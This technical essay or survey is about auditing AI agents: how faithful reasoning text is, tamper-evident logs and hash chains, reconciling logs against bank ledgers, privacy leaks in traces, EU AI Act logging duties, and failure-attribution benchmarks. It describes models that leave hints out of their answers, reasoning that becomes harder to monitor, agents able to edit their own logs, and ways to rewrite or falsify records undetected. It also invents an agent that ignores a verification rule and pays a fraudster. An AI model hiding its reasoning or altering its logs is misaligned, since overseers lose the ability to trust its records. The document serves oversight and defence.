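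DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate was 74.8% in Young's experiment, nearly twice its rate in the earlier one. Young's hints were more explicit, his grader was probably more lenient, and the model may have changed between the two experiments. A model's faithfulness rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which hints and grader were used.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the hint test itself, arguing that reasoning text can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might draw a model's attention to an answer that the model then accepts for the reasons it gives. The paper also warns that keyword searches can mislead, because a model may mention a hint that did not influence it.

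Even with these doubts, Young's data support keeping reasoning text alongside the self-report. A keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this gap suppression. But the models were told to select exactly one answer, so this may only be another case of a short report omitting information.

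All of these are exam questions. An agent's text can be checked in better ways because the agent also does work. According to *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025), psychologists who had people think aloud also couldn't assume that the words matched the thinking, so they classified each remark and compared it with an independent record of what the person did. For an agent, the log can serve as that record. If the reasoning text includes "I have compared the new number with the old one", the log should contain an earlier call that returned the old number.

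The same paper notes that most tests judge a whole reasoning text at once, for example by cutting it short to see whether the answer changes, so they can't show which parts mattered. It suggests changing one part, such as the result of a check, and seeing whether the answer changes with it. In a test copy of the accounts agent, a developer could replace "the supplier confirmed the new details" with "the supplier denied the new details". If the agent still updated the record, the company would know that this sentence did not decide the outcome.

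### Summaries and hidden reasoning

Many companies never receive the full reasoning text. Some providers return only a summary, and Li and colleagues warn that a summary can drop hesitation and self-correction, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They leave measuring this loss to future work, but an invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose the model wrote this before step 4:

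"New bank details. This could be fraud. The instructions say to confirm by phone, but I have no phone tool. I will update them anyway."

The provider's summary might read "Updating the supplier's bank details to match the invoice", from which the company might conclude that the model hadn't noticed the danger. The company would learn from the full text that the agent needed a way to ask a person for help.

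Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found dedicated reasoning text in only 670 of the 5,851 sessions in their collection. The text's median length was 40 characters, which they take as a sign that it was summarised.

Providers have reasons to withhold the full text. Davies and Bearman mention that competitors could train their own models on it and that it sometimes contains dangerous information. They recommend giving qualified outside evaluators access instead of publishing it.

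Reasoning text can also become less useful as evidence when a company moves to a newer model. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. Davies and Bearman cite similar concerns from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, although DeepMind still describes the reasoning text of its Gemini 4 Argon as legible and informative. A company that relies on reasoning text should therefore repeat its tests every time it changes models.

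The harness should record whether it received the model's full reasoning, a provider's summary or nothing. An empty field is not evidence that the model did no reasoning. The provider may have withheld the text, and research models can already do some of their reasoning in internal states without writing it down.

### Reasoning reconstructed afterwards

If there is no reasoning text, an investigator may be tempted to ask a model why the agent acted as it did. Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Watson*, developed a careful way of doing this for models that answer without writing out their reasoning. Asking such a model to explain itself while it works would change its input and possibly its behaviour, so Watson runs afterwards:

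1. A second copy of the model, with the same settings, receives the original input and output.
2. It writes at least ten possible lines of reasoning from one to the other.
3. Watson hides parts of the original input one at a time and measures how much each part affects the output.
4. Another model discards any reasoning that neglects the influential parts or dwells on the unimportant ones.
5. A further model merges what is left into one explanation.

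For step 4 of the invoice run, the third stage could produce real evidence. If hiding the email's sentence about new bank details made the update much less likely, that sentence probably mattered. The explanation is weaker evidence because the second copy is given the outcome before writing it. Either "the supplier must have changed banks" or "the standing instruction requires current records" could explain how the same email led to the same update.

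Rombaut and colleagues compared Watson's explanations with the written reasoning of a small model, Qwen3-8B. A judge model rated the two equivalent for 212 (69%) of the 307 questions that Qwen3-8B answered the same way with and without written reasoning. Rombaut and colleagues suggest that Watson's explanation may be the better one in some of the mismatches, since a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. That is possible, but if both matches and mismatches can count in Watson's favour, the comparison can't show how accurate Watson is.

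The explanations can still help with debugging. In one case, a developer learned from Watson that a programming agent was concentrating on a test file. After the developer added a hint that the fault was elsewhere, the agent found the right file. In a larger trial, automatic hints based on Watson's explanations led one agent to the faulty code in 75 of 103 tasks, compared with 71 when the hints were based on the agent's answers alone. For a second agent, the figures were 34 and 33 out of 57. Neither difference was statistically significant.

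Wang and colleagues point out that the original agent never produced the reasoning Watson provides, and that the same evidence can lead to different reconstructions. If the company stored such an explanation in the field for reasoning text, an investigator could mistake a later guess for something the agent wrote before it paid the fraudster. The log should label the explanation as an inference and record the method, model and date.

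### Observed, stated or inferred

The same labelling works for the whole log. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes one format, Agent Execution Records, that already keeps an agent's intentions, observations and inferences in separate fields. A simple version for the company would mark every entry in one of three ways:

- **Observed:** software outside the model recorded it as it happened.
- **Stated:** the model wrote it, as in a plan, reasoning text or a self-report.
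- **Inferred:** a person or program worked it out from other entries.

Here are some entries for step 4:

| Entry | Mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent called `update_supplier` with an account ending in 7754 | Observed | Harness |
| The database then held the new number | Observed | Value read back after the call |
| "The invoice has new bank details, so I will update them" | Stated | Output of model call m4 |
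| The number came from the email | Inferred | Search for the same number in earlier tool results |
| The agent assumed that the supplier had changed banks | Inferred | Reconstruction with Watson, three weeks later |

The two inferences differ greatly in strength, because anyone can repeat the search for the number, but a second attempt to reconstruct the assumption might give a different result. Besides being marked as inferred, every such entry should therefore name the method and the entries used to infer it. A provider's summary of the reasoning can count as stated if the record labels it as a summary.

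Each mark applies to one fact. If the agent writes "confirmed by telephone" in a tool call, the tool call is marked as observed and the confirmation only as stated.

Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about a model's reasoning should list each link in the argument and label it as supported, unsupported or assumed. If an auditor claims that the agent ignored the rule about telephoning suppliers, the log may support two links: the rule was in the model's input, and no call to a telephone tool followed. The third link, that the model considered the rule and decided against it, is an assumption unless the reasoning text mentions the rule. Even then, the only evidence is the model's own account.

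## Keeping the record complete, unaltered and lawful

Marking an entry as observed doesn't guarantee that the software recorded everything else, or that nobody has changed the entry since. A record with well-chosen fields can still fail in several ways, and any of these could happen to the invoice run:

- The harness sends its records in batches and crashes just after step 6. The last batch disappears, so the log ends before the payment.
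- The administrator who let the agent edit supplier records also manages the log, and deletes step 4 to avoid blame.
- The company's storage erases records after 30 days, and the real supplier asks for its money after 45.
- Everyone in the IT department can open the log and read the suppliers' emails.

Records can also lose entries even when nothing crashes and nobody tampers with them. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the records of programming agents with a second record kept outside the harness. One harness, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent three, the harness rejected the reply and requested a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejected replies left gaps in the records of 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and the saved records showed no sign of them. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled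 a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

### A write path outside the agent's permissions

An agent that can run shell commands can usually edit any file its user account can edit. If the harness writes the log under the same account, the agent can change it, perhaps by accident while tidying a folder. The harness or gateway should instead send entries to another machine, using credentials that can add entries but not change or delete them. The agent should not have access to these credentials, because it could use them to add false entries.

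For 84 of their runs, Dai and colleagues also blocked every network route except a proxy that logged all traffic with the model. No outside connection succeeded in any of these runs.

Such barriers restrain the agent but not the people who run the log store, so the company should give that job to someone who doesn't manage the agent or its permissions.

### Sequence numbers

If each entry has a number and entry 4 gets lost on the way to the store, a reader will see entry 3 followed by entry 5. This works only if the program that handles the action assigns the number before the action starts. If the store numbers entries as they arrive, a lost entry leaves no gap.

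*HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating multi-agent systems, puts recording programs at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and delegations. Each program numbers its own entries, so a missing entry leaves a visible gap in the numbering. An action that avoids all five points is never numbered, so it leaves no gap.

Sequence numbers don't show whether entries are missing from the end of a run. If the entries for steps 6 and 7 disappear, entries 1 to 5 still look complete. A closing entry with the total count solves this, because if it is missing, either the run didn't finish or the log has lost its last entries. A company that samples its traces should also record which numbers it discarded, so that nobody mistakes them for losses.

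### A hash chain over steps 3 to 5

A hash chain makes it harder to change an entry after the harness has written it. Each entry's hash covers both its own content and the hash of the entry before it. The idea is older than AI agents: *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that approves or refuses agents' tool calls from a separate machine, computes the hash of entry *n* as

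*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, content of entry *n*)

SHA-256 is a standard function whose result is 64 characters long. The chain below uses invented hashes of four characters and leaves out the model calls:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Looked up S-208, account ending in 3391 | 7c1e | a94f |
| 4 | Updated S-208, new account ending in 7754 | a94f | 2d80 |
| 5 | Checked amount, 4,800 euros | 2d80 | e63b |

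Suppose the administrator later edits entry 4 so that the new account ends in 3391, as if the agent had changed nothing. A program that checks the chain recomputes the hash of entry 4 and gets 51c7 instead of 2d80. If the administrator replaces the stored hash with 51c7, entry 5 no longer matches, because it still contains 2d80. To hide the edit, the administrator has to recompute entry 5 and every entry after it.

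Someone with full control of the log can do this in seconds. The result is a chain that passes every check:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Looked up S-208, account ending in 3391 | 7c1e | a94f |
| 4 | Updated S-208, new account ending in 3391 | a94f | 51c7 |
| 5 | Checked amount, 4,800 euros | 51c7 | 08fa |

The hashes protect an entry only once the harness has written it. If the harness had written the false account number in the first place, it would have produced the same chain. It could also have left out the update and numbered the amount check 4, and that chain would have passed too.

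Dai and colleagues confirmed this with aider, another programming harness. They added a hash chain to its record, then made the record omit the model's reply in 14 runs and include an invented sentence in 14 others. The chain passed the check in all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) guarantees that its recorder protects the entries it receives, but explicitly doesn't guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

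### An external witness

To detect a complete rewrite, someone outside the administrator's control has to keep a copy of a recent hash. If a time-stamping service received e63b after step 5, that hash won't match the 08fa in the rewritten chain. The service doesn't need to see the invoice.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a blockchain for this purpose and mentions time-stamping services and public append-only logs as alternatives. It warns that if the company runs the second log itself, an auditor still has to trust the company. Emailing the latest hash to an outside accountant every evening would give the auditor better evidence than storing it on another of the company's own servers.

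The remaining risk depends on how often the company deposits a hash. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a control system for robots, points out that the interval determines how much recent history could disappear unnoticed, and suggests a deposit after every privileged action in risky settings. With 300 runs of 14 spans a day, a daily deposit would mean that up to 4,200 spans could disappear this way. A deposit before each payment would take 300 × 32 = 9,600 bytes a day, and the record of step 4 would be fixed before any money moved.

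### Comparing the log with an independent record

Even a witnessed chain can be false or incomplete from the start. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a constructed example in which a signed, hash-chained log lists three emails with attachments, but the mail server delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside the logged path, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account.

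Zhao and colleagues also prove that no amount of signing can close this gap. Suppose an agent makes and logs 9,000 approved payments in a month. If it also made an unapproved payment and left it out, the log would be identical, signatures and hashes included, so nobody who reads only the log can confirm that every payment had approval. The claim is easier to disprove, because one payment on the bank's ledger with no match in a complete list of approvals is enough.

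The bank's ledger is the obvious independent record of payments, and the company should compare it with the log in both directions. A payment that appears only in the ledger suggests a missing log entry, and one that appears only in the log suggests a failed or invented payment. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) sets out the same rule for agents in general, requiring every observed change to match an executed action in the log and every executed action in the log to match an observed change.

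When a log is compared with an outside record, each entry may match only once. In the earlier example of the bank's lost reply, the bank paid twice but the log showed one successful payment. A program that checks only whether each bank payment resembles some log entry will accept both payments. Dai and colleagues found the same weakness in their own comparison when they asked a model to plant false text in agents' records. All 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence passed until the comparison allowed each outside entry to match only once.

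The agent should also have its own bank login, so that the company can tell the agent's payments from the staff's. For step 4, the database's own list of changes can serve the same purpose as the bank's ledger.

When Dai and colleagues fixed their comparison rules in advance, they found 64 of 66 planted alterations and no false signs of fabrication in 84 unaltered records. In an earlier set, they found 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exemptions they had planned beforehand, the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. Exemptions added later reduced this to one. A company should therefore expect to spend some time dealing with false alarms before it relies on such a comparison.

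Careful reading is a poor substitute for the outside record. In a separate test without that record, one language model detected 49% of alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of genuine records. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, detected 37% of alterations and wrongly flagged 10% of genuine records.

The outside record has to capture information before it can be falsified. In 14 further runs, Dai and colleagues changed any failed test results into passes before they reached the model or the log, so a copy of the model's traffic contained the same false results. The operating system's record of how the test program had ended revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

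A model provider's stored copies of model calls can also be used to check a record. The provider's copies of 708 calls matched the outside record byte for byte. This check is possible only while the provider keeps the copies, so a company that asks its provider not to store its data gives up the check.

Most companies would have to set up the second record themselves. Dai and colleagues audited 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A language model did the audit, quoting the source code, and a second model agreed with it on 15 of the 16 frameworks.

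The bank's ledger and the agent's log agree about the fraudulent payment of 4,800 euros to the account ending in 7754. Reconciling them confirms that the record is true, but somebody still has to find out that the account belongs to a fraudster.

### Whether to stop the agent when logging fails

AgentTrace is designed so that a logging failure never stops the agent. The opposite rule, blocking any action that can't be recorded, has its own dangers. An outage of the log store would halt the company's work, and an attacker could cause one deliberately. Stopping in the middle of a run can also leave work half done, for example with an account number changed but no payment made.

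The position of the recording software often determines by default whether an agent can keep acting when recording fails. If every payment has to pass through a gateway that also writes the log, the agent can't pay while the gateway is down. If a monitor only watches from the operating system, the agent may carry on after the monitor fails.

If the log store is unavailable for 0.1% of the year, or about nine hours, and payments are spread evenly, about 110 of the accounts agent's 109,500 invoices are affected. Holding them for a few hours does little harm, because suppliers rarely expect payment the same day. Paying them without a record would be riskier, especially if someone caused the outage to hide a payment. For an agent that shuts down overheating machines, however, waiting for the log can be more dangerous than acting without a record, because the delay could cause an accident.

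A sensible policy therefore depends on the action. For the accounts agent it could be:

| Action | If the log store is unavailable |
|---|---|
| Read an email or look up a supplier | Continue, and keep the records on the local disk |
| Change a supplier's details | Continue only if the old value is safely on the local disk |
| Make a payment | Wait |

Before making a payment, the harness should write a start event, as AgentTrace does. It should also wait for the log store to confirm the event before calling the bank. If the store then fails before the harness can record the result, the harness should make no further payments until logging works again. Its first entry after an outage should give the start and end of the gap, because an analyst might otherwise assume the agent was inactive during that time.

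### Personal data and secrets in traces

A more complete record is more dangerous if it leaks. The email in step 2 may mention that the supplier's bookkeeper is ill, and tool arguments can contain passwords. If one agent reads invoices and another pays them, the first may forward the whole email even though the second needs only the amount and the account.

In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured how often agents pass on private data that a task doesn't require. They wrote 1,000 tasks from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each task came with private fields, typically 29, of which the agents typically needed three. Five models did each task twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with a worker. Half the tasks included an attack. A trace counted as a leak if any private field the task didn't require appeared in a channel, word for word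 or in paraphrase.

| Where the data appeared | Share of 4,979 traces |
|---|---|
| Final output, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Any of the three, two agents | 68.9% |

In 41.7% of all traces, the final output was clean but the messages or memory contained a leak. A check of final outputs would therefore miss about 61% (41.7/68.9) of the traces with a leak. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the 41.7% as the share of violations that such a check would miss, but it is a share of all traces.

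The rates ranged from 28.1% of messages for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% for Mistral Large. All five models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. The set-up also matters. In a smaller test of four agent frameworks without attacks, only 28% to 35% of traces had leaks in messages. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute these lower rates to the absence of attacks, but tasks without attacks in the main experiment had a rate of 69.3%, so the attacks can't explain the difference.

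The test of logs covered only a sample of 100 tasks per model. For every model, more than 60% of the logs contained unneeded private data, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85% did. Sometimes the agent had mentioned a private fact in its reasoning text but not passed it to a tool. A "leak" here means that data went further than the task required, not that an outsider read it, though anyone who breaks into the log store could.

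### What protection costs an investigator

The company can remove sensitive content before storing the trace, keep it in a separate store, or restrict who may read it. An investigator of the invoice fraud would pay a different price for each:

| Measure | Who can still read the content | Cost to the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction before storage | Nobody | The removed text is gone for good, including anything removed by mistake |
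| Separate storage | People with access to the second store | Extra time, and a dead end if that store has already deleted the email |
| Access control | People whose role or case permits it | The wait for approval |

Redaction hinders the investigator most and often protects less than intended. El Yagoubi and colleagues searched 1,000 labelled passages for marked strings and known formats, such as credit card numbers, and found only 18% of the leaks, because most were paraphrases. Adding a language model raised this to 93%, with false alarms on about 5% of harmless passages. In the invoice run, a filter for ten-digit numbers would delete both account numbers, which are the best evidence of the fraud, and leave the remark about the bookkeeper's illness.

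A company can also redact the agents' messages themselves. The log would then at least match what the receiving agent received. In a test of 120 tasks, redacting messages reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. If the company redacts only the log's copy, the harness should mark every removal, or an investigator may conclude that the agent never received the text.

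A mixture makes sense for most companies. The harness can always remove passwords and access keys, since an investigator needs to know which credential the agent used but not its value. Emails and internal messages belong in the separate store. Access control should cover both stores and record each time someone reads from them, because someone who opens hundreds of suppliers' emails without a case to investigate is also a risk.

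### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An agent that ranks a company's job applicants would count as high-risk, but one that pays the company's invoices probably would not.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to technically allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system, follow it after it reaches the market, and monitor its use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must record the times of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

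Article 19 covers *providers*, the organisations that develop such systems or market them under their own name. According to the text reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 covers *deployers*, the organisations that use the systems. Bauer Group's draft compliance guide, *Record-Keeping*, gives the same six-month minimum for deployers under Article 26(6). The guide also presents the biometric list as a minimum for every high-risk system, but the text of Article 12 doesn't support this.

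None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is now 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030, according to Modulos, a vendor of compliance software. Agents change often, so many may not stay exempt for long.

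Zhao and colleagues point out that Article 12 requires recording but doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient where people and AI share high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear roles or weak oversight. For example, a log might show that a recruiter approved a ranking, but not whether she had a chance to question it.

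Vendors already offer hashed logs as evidence of compliance. In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) describe their own company's platform, which links these logs to Articles 12, 19 and 26(6). Neither Article 12 nor Article 19 mentions hashes. Even with a hashed log, a buyer would need an independent record to check that the log is complete.

### Six months of logs and as little data as possible

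European data protection law limits how complete the record can be, because its principle of data minimisation allows an organisation to process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. The principle applies to the accounts agent too, because the emails name people. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) notes that the problem grows when an outside monitoring service logs the inputs.

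They propose checking only a system's settings and other metadata, without reading prompts or personal data. This would confirm that logging was on and that a rule let the agent edit supplier records, but not that the agent changed supplier S-208's account.

Article 19 allows a compromise because its minimum retention period applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. Article 12 requires logs of relevant events but doesn't specify whether they must include whole emails. The company could delete most emails after six months but keep the times, actions, approvals and changed fields for longer. It would need a reason for each period. Six months may be too short to preserve evidence of a fraud that only the annual audit uncovers, so the company should be able to suspend deletion for a run under investigation.

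Deleting content needn't break the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* computes each entry's hash from a code derived from the content instead of the content, so the system can later erase the encrypted content, keep the entry and record the erasure as a new entry. Because short values such as account numbers are easy to guess, the code should include a random number that the company erases together with the content.

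### Standards still in draft

The main international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, isn't finished. Zhao and colleagues list it as a final draft that has been at the formal vote stage (50.20) since 28 August 2026. A European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, was still awaiting approval at the end of September.

Zhao and colleagues also examine a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, on identity and permissions for agents. The draft requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields, which include the action the agent requested but not the arguments that determine its effect. A log of the invoice run could meet this minimum with an unbroken hash chain and the entry "pay invoice" but omit the account that received the money.

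## Finding the cause of a failed run or an incident

If the log records the account that received the money, the company can work out why the agent paid it by tracing the payment at step 6 back to the update at step 4.

### Working back from the harm

An investigator could get from the payment to its cause in four stages:

1. Establish the harm. The bank's ledger shows 4,800 euros going to the account ending in 7754. The company phones the supplier on a number it already had, and the supplier doesn't recognise the account.
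2. Follow the data backwards. Step 6 took the account number from the supplier database, step 4 had put it there, and step 2 had extracted it from the email. Step 5 handled only the amount, so it isn't on this path.
3. List the candidates. These are the points where a different action would have kept the money safe. They include conditions that the company set before the run, such as the rule that lets agents edit supplier records.
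4. Test the candidates. Change one of them, run the task again from that point and see whether the harm still occurs.

The second stage is quick only if the record of step 4 names the source of the new number.

The fourth stage needs a copy of the system with a test bank, since nobody wants to pay the fraudster again. Suppose the recorded input of model call m4 shows that the harness had dropped the rule about confirming new account numbers by phone. The investigator makes one change at a time and reruns the task ten times for each, with these invented results:

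| Change | Reruns that paid the false account |
|---|---|
| None | 9 of 10 |
| Remove the new bank details from the email | 0 of 10 |
| Have a clerk phone the supplier before the update at step 4 | 0 of 10 |
| Check the amount twice at step 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Restore the missing rule before m4 | 1 of 10 |

The first row is necessary because an agent may act differently on the same input. If the agent had paid the fraudster in only two of the ten unchanged reruns, the absence of false payments after a change might have been due to chance.

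The false email and the unchecked update were both necessary for the loss, but the company can't control what fraudsters send. The last row shows why the agent made the update, and the company could fix that cause in the harness.

### Which step counts as the cause

Researchers call this task failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave it a formal definition. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake that agent *i* made at step *t*, replace it with a correct action, leave the earlier steps alone and let the later ones follow from the correction. Call the new run τ′. The mistake is a *decisive error* if

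*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ′) = 0

If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause. In the invoice run, either refusing the update at step 4 or holding the payment at step 6 would have saved the money, so the cause is the error at step 4.

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest failure in the causal chain that the agent never recovers from. That is also step 4 here, but this definition and Zhang and colleagues' can pick out different errors. In one run that both groups labelled, Zhang and colleagues marked an error that the coordinating agent later got around by handing the work to another agent. Barke and colleagues marked a later mistake about a file, after which the run could not recover.

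Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) define the cause in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. Taken literally, that is step 6, since the agent could still have asked someone about the account after step 4. But in practice they move the blame to a later step only if that step was supposed to catch the error. Step 5 checked only the amount, so they would still blame step 4. If step 5 had been a check of the supplier's bank details, they would blame step 5 instead.

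Two people can agree on everything that happened in a run and still name different steps as the cause of its failure if they define "cause" differently, so an investigator should say which definition a finding uses.

### Kinds of failure

Barke and colleagues read 170 failed runs from 11 settings, including online shopping, cloud services and web research, and sorted the critical failures into nine categories. The last column gives each category's lowest and highest share across their four groups of runs.

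| Category | What went wrong | Share of critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction or plan adherence | The agent ignored its instructions or did something outside the plan | 18–33% |
| Invention of information | It made up, changed or left out facts | 3–18% |
| Invalid invocation | It sent a malformed tool call | 0–2% |
| Misinterpretation of tool output | It misread a result | 21–34% |
| Intent–plan misalignment | It misunderstood the user's goal | 0–15% |
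| Under-specified intent | It lacked information it needed | 0–33% |
| Intent not supported | No tool could do the job | 0–7% |
| Guardrails triggered | A safety rule or access limit blocked it | 0–21% |
| System failure | A service was unreachable | 0–14% |

Ordinary error codes catch malformed calls and unreachable services best, but together these made up only 2% to 14% of the critical failures in each group. An engineer who searches a trace for errors will therefore usually miss the cause.

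Step 4 shows that the category can depend on how much the log contains. If the model had received the rule about phoning suppliers, its update counts as a failure to follow instructions. If the harness had dropped the rule, none of the nine categories fits well, because the categories describe what the agent did, and the fault was in the software around it.

MAST, an earlier catalogue by Cemri and colleagues, covers such faults better. It groups failures of multi-agent systems by whether they arise in design, coordination or verification. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), the MAST study found 14 kinds of failure in more than 1,600 traces, and found that poor coordination and poor system design did as much harm as the errors of individual models. If the engineers labelled the invoice run's failure "design", they would check the harness. If they labelled it "instruction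 adherence", they might rewrite a prompt that the model never received in full.

### How well language models find the step

Reading traces takes people a long time, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. Zhang and colleagues built the first large test, Who&When, from 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run.

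GPT-4o looked for the mistake in each log in three ways: reading the whole log at once, judging one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half it thought contained the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was best for naming the agent that made the mistake, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Judging one step at a time was best for naming the step, but was right only 14.2% of the time.

Some of these results were worse than guessing. In the shorter runs, which have at most ten steps, a random choice finds the right step 19% of the time, but GPT-4o found it about 13% of the time when it read the whole log. On the longest runs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy.

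Another early test, *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), used 148 long traces in which people had labeled the errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

Results have improved a good deal since then:

| Test | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best simple prompt for each measure, GPT-4o (2025) | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | AgentRx, with three newer models | 50–60% | 36–40% |
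| Who&When | DeFA, with GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, sample of 300 runs | DeFA, with GLM-5.2 | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| TraceElephant, 220 runs | An agent that searches the trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |

The figures for how often a method names the right agent are less useful than they look. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in one run, so a method can name the right agent but the wrong step. The invoice run has only one agent, so naming it would not help locate the error.

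DeFA has the best results in the table. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, describe how it does by program what the investigator did by hand:

1. It links each request to its result, and each piece of information to the later steps that used it.
2. It marks steps that may have broken the task's requirements.
3. It traces where each suspect step got its information and what later steps did with it.
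4. A language model compares the suspects and chooses the one whose correction would most plausibly have saved the run.

In one run, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. It retrieved a ranking at step 12, compared the two lists at step 16 and answered five at step 19. The correct answer was six. The retrieved ranking contained the missing film, so DeFA identified the comparison at step 16 as the source of the error, matching the human label.

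In its first stage, DeFA has to work out the links from the text. A log that records which request produced a result and which earlier step supplied a value would already contain many of these links. That might make DeFA more accurate, but Deng and colleagues didn't test it.

AgentRx generates checks for each step from the tool descriptions, any company policy and the run so far. When a shopping agent reported 11 available T-shirts, for example, AgentRx recounted them in the tool's reply and found a different number. A language model then reads the list of failed checks and picks the critical step.

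Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx finds the step that caused a failure 75% more often on average than an adapted version of the 2025 methods. The gains are smaller when the baseline is the same model reading the same runs without the checks. Accuracy rose from 29.9% to 42.7% on shopping tasks and from 32.6% to at most 36.4% on Magentic-One, a general-purpose multi-agent system.

The checks can also mislead. In one run, the coordinating agent wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and planned the rest of its work around it. The failed checks highlighted a safety block at step 51, and AgentRx identified that block as the cause, although it was a consequence of the earlier mistake.

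### Planted errors are easier to find

The 80.3% for Who&When Pro mostly reflects an easier test. The same model found the right step in 69.7% of those runs just by reading the whole log, compared with 17.9% in the original Who&When. *Who&When Pro* planted errors in runs under controlled conditions, which makes the labels more certain but may also make the errors stand out. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated".

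Natural errors often look ordinary. For example, an update to a supplier's account number looks the same whether the number is genuine or not. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the numerical representations that a language model forms of each step as it reads a trace. They found that the representation of the root-cause step closely resembled those of the other steps, in both their own data and Who&When. They trained a separate program to distinguish the root-cause step from the others, and it beat the best earlier method by 5.7 points on one half of Who&When and 9.2 on the other.

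In Chen and colleagues' tests on Magentic-One, the method was also worse at finding decisive steps that came early in a run. It found 52% of those in the last third but only 8% of those in the first third. Mistakes in early planning may have no visible effect until much later, so the failures that are hardest for people to trace are also hard for models.

Larger models alone don't solve the problem of finding the steps that caused a failure. In *FALAT* (2026), the best model without a special search method, Claude Sonnet 4, found 38.8% of these steps in the shorter Who&When runs and 18.9% in the longer ones. With the paper's method, which follows dependencies much as DeFA does, the best figures were 46.0% and 29.1%.

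### How far people agree

The closest thing to a human baseline is how often the human labelers agreed with each other. The three experts who labeled Who&When spent 84 hours on 184 runs, or about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, agreement before any discussion was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Barke and colleagues report much higher agreement, with a kappa of 0.89 on 30 of their runs.

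Even labels that experts have discussed can be doubtful. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined 29 of the Who&When runs and found 14 of the labels uncertain. In seven of these, they saw no clear error at the labelled step. In nine, the agents had tried several plans in turn, and each attempt had failed for its own reason.

GPT-5 found the right step in 53% of the 15 runs with clear labels, but in only 7% of the other 14. These percentages are rough because there are so few runs, but they suggest that a score on Who&When partly measures whether a model's answers match the annotators' judgement. A method that scored 100% would also have reproduced the annotators' doubtful choices.

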